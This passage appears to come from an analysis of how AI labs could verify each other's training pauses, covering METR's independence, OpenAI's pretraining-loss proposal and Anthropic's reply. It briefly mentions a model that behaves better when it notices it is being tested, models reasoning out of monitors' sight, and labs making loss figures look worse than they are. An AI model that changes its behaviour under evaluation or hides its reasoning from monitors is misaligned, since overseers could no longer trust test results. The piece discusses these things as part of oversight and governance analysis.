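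The evaluators' independence is also in question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The companies have also given METR access and free tokens for using their models.

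METR's published work is the best answer to the charge that it is too close to the labs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also pointed out that Anthropic had said in the public version of the report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, while one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. An evaluator willing to publish these findings would probably not lie about a training run.

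Gyges is right that METR has no authority, but a competitor that only wants information doesn't need METR to have any. If Anthropic ended METR's access during a pause, competitors would learn something from that.

OpenAI's arrangement is newer, announced in mid-November. It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but according to OpenAI's announcement, the company can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. For a training pause, the right to request a delay may matter more than the redactions. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so even a two-week delay would have held back outside confirmation until after the pause ended.

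METR works inside both companies. If each would stop training larger models only once the other had stopped, both could ask METR to check, and METR could report to each without revealing how the other trains its models. No agreement of this kind is public, and a lawyer might worry about an evaluator passing information between competitors. Using METR would still be much quicker than building a new inspection system.

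Competitors can't use METR's November study to confirm that Anthropic delayed its training run, because METR's access for that study ended a month before Anthropic announced the delay. They would need a newer statement, preferably one that lists the clusters the evaluators checked and the dates they checked them.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI has proposed measuring progress itself and setting limits on it, which is more ambitious than confirming individual pauses. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower values are better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called pretraining loss. OpenAI measures it on a set of its internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der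 Perplexity messen* (2026) explains.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary, GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.5, which means that predicting the next piece of text was on average as hard as choosing between two or three equally likely options. OpenAI links a loss of about 0.76 to the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

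Under the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised Pachocki's disclosure, published Anthropic's own losses in return and set out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 reported. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

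| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI, unreleased, November | 0.732 | Not known |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
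| Anthropic, unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

His first objection is that pretraining loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger of the two. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from GPT-4.5, the measure hardly moved at OpenAI in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A rival watching only this number would have thought OpenAI was barely advancing during the time OpenAI was developing reasoning models.

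The second objection is that labs could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how training winds down, add other training goals, or let the test text drift away from what the model has learned. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so this would barely hurt a lab's business. To look weaker on a broad capability index, though, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie.

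Third, Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic gave four of its recent models much the same training after pretraining, and the larger ones behaved better in automated tests. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

The evidence for this last point is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down where humans can monitor it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks the models used as monitors will improve as well.

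The first two objections are much stronger, and they apply to any attempt to verify a pause by pretraining loss alone. METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in capability, so even the capability gained from a given drop in loss seems to change.

A competitor also can't check the numbers, because it has neither OpenAI's private source code nor the unreleased models. Labs also split up text and choose test data in different ways, so Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 don't show which model is better. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within one lab is still useful, and he is probably right. But if a lab's figure stopped falling for three months, its rivals would have to take the lab's or its evaluators' word that it was measuring its best model.

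Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding three kinds of measurement: capability scores after reinforcement learning, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research AI does itself. Embedded evaluators would test the strongest internal models. Several measures are harder to game than one number, but they also give labs more to argue about when they set a limit.

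Competitors may be most interested in the figures in his reply for models that Anthropic had not released. The September model scored higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The November model, which Anthropic was already using internally, scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Anthropic's released models had gained 4.7 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, so at that rate it was holding back about three months of progress.

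Anthropic published these figures four days after announcing its delay. They support part of what Archimedes had suspected on LessWrong, since Anthropic had evidently finished pretraining a stronger model before the delay and could spend those weeks on the model's later training. The delay may still be sincere, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing figures that weaken its claim to be making a sacrifice. But a competitor would have been wrong to conclude from the announcement that Anthropic had nothing better on the way.
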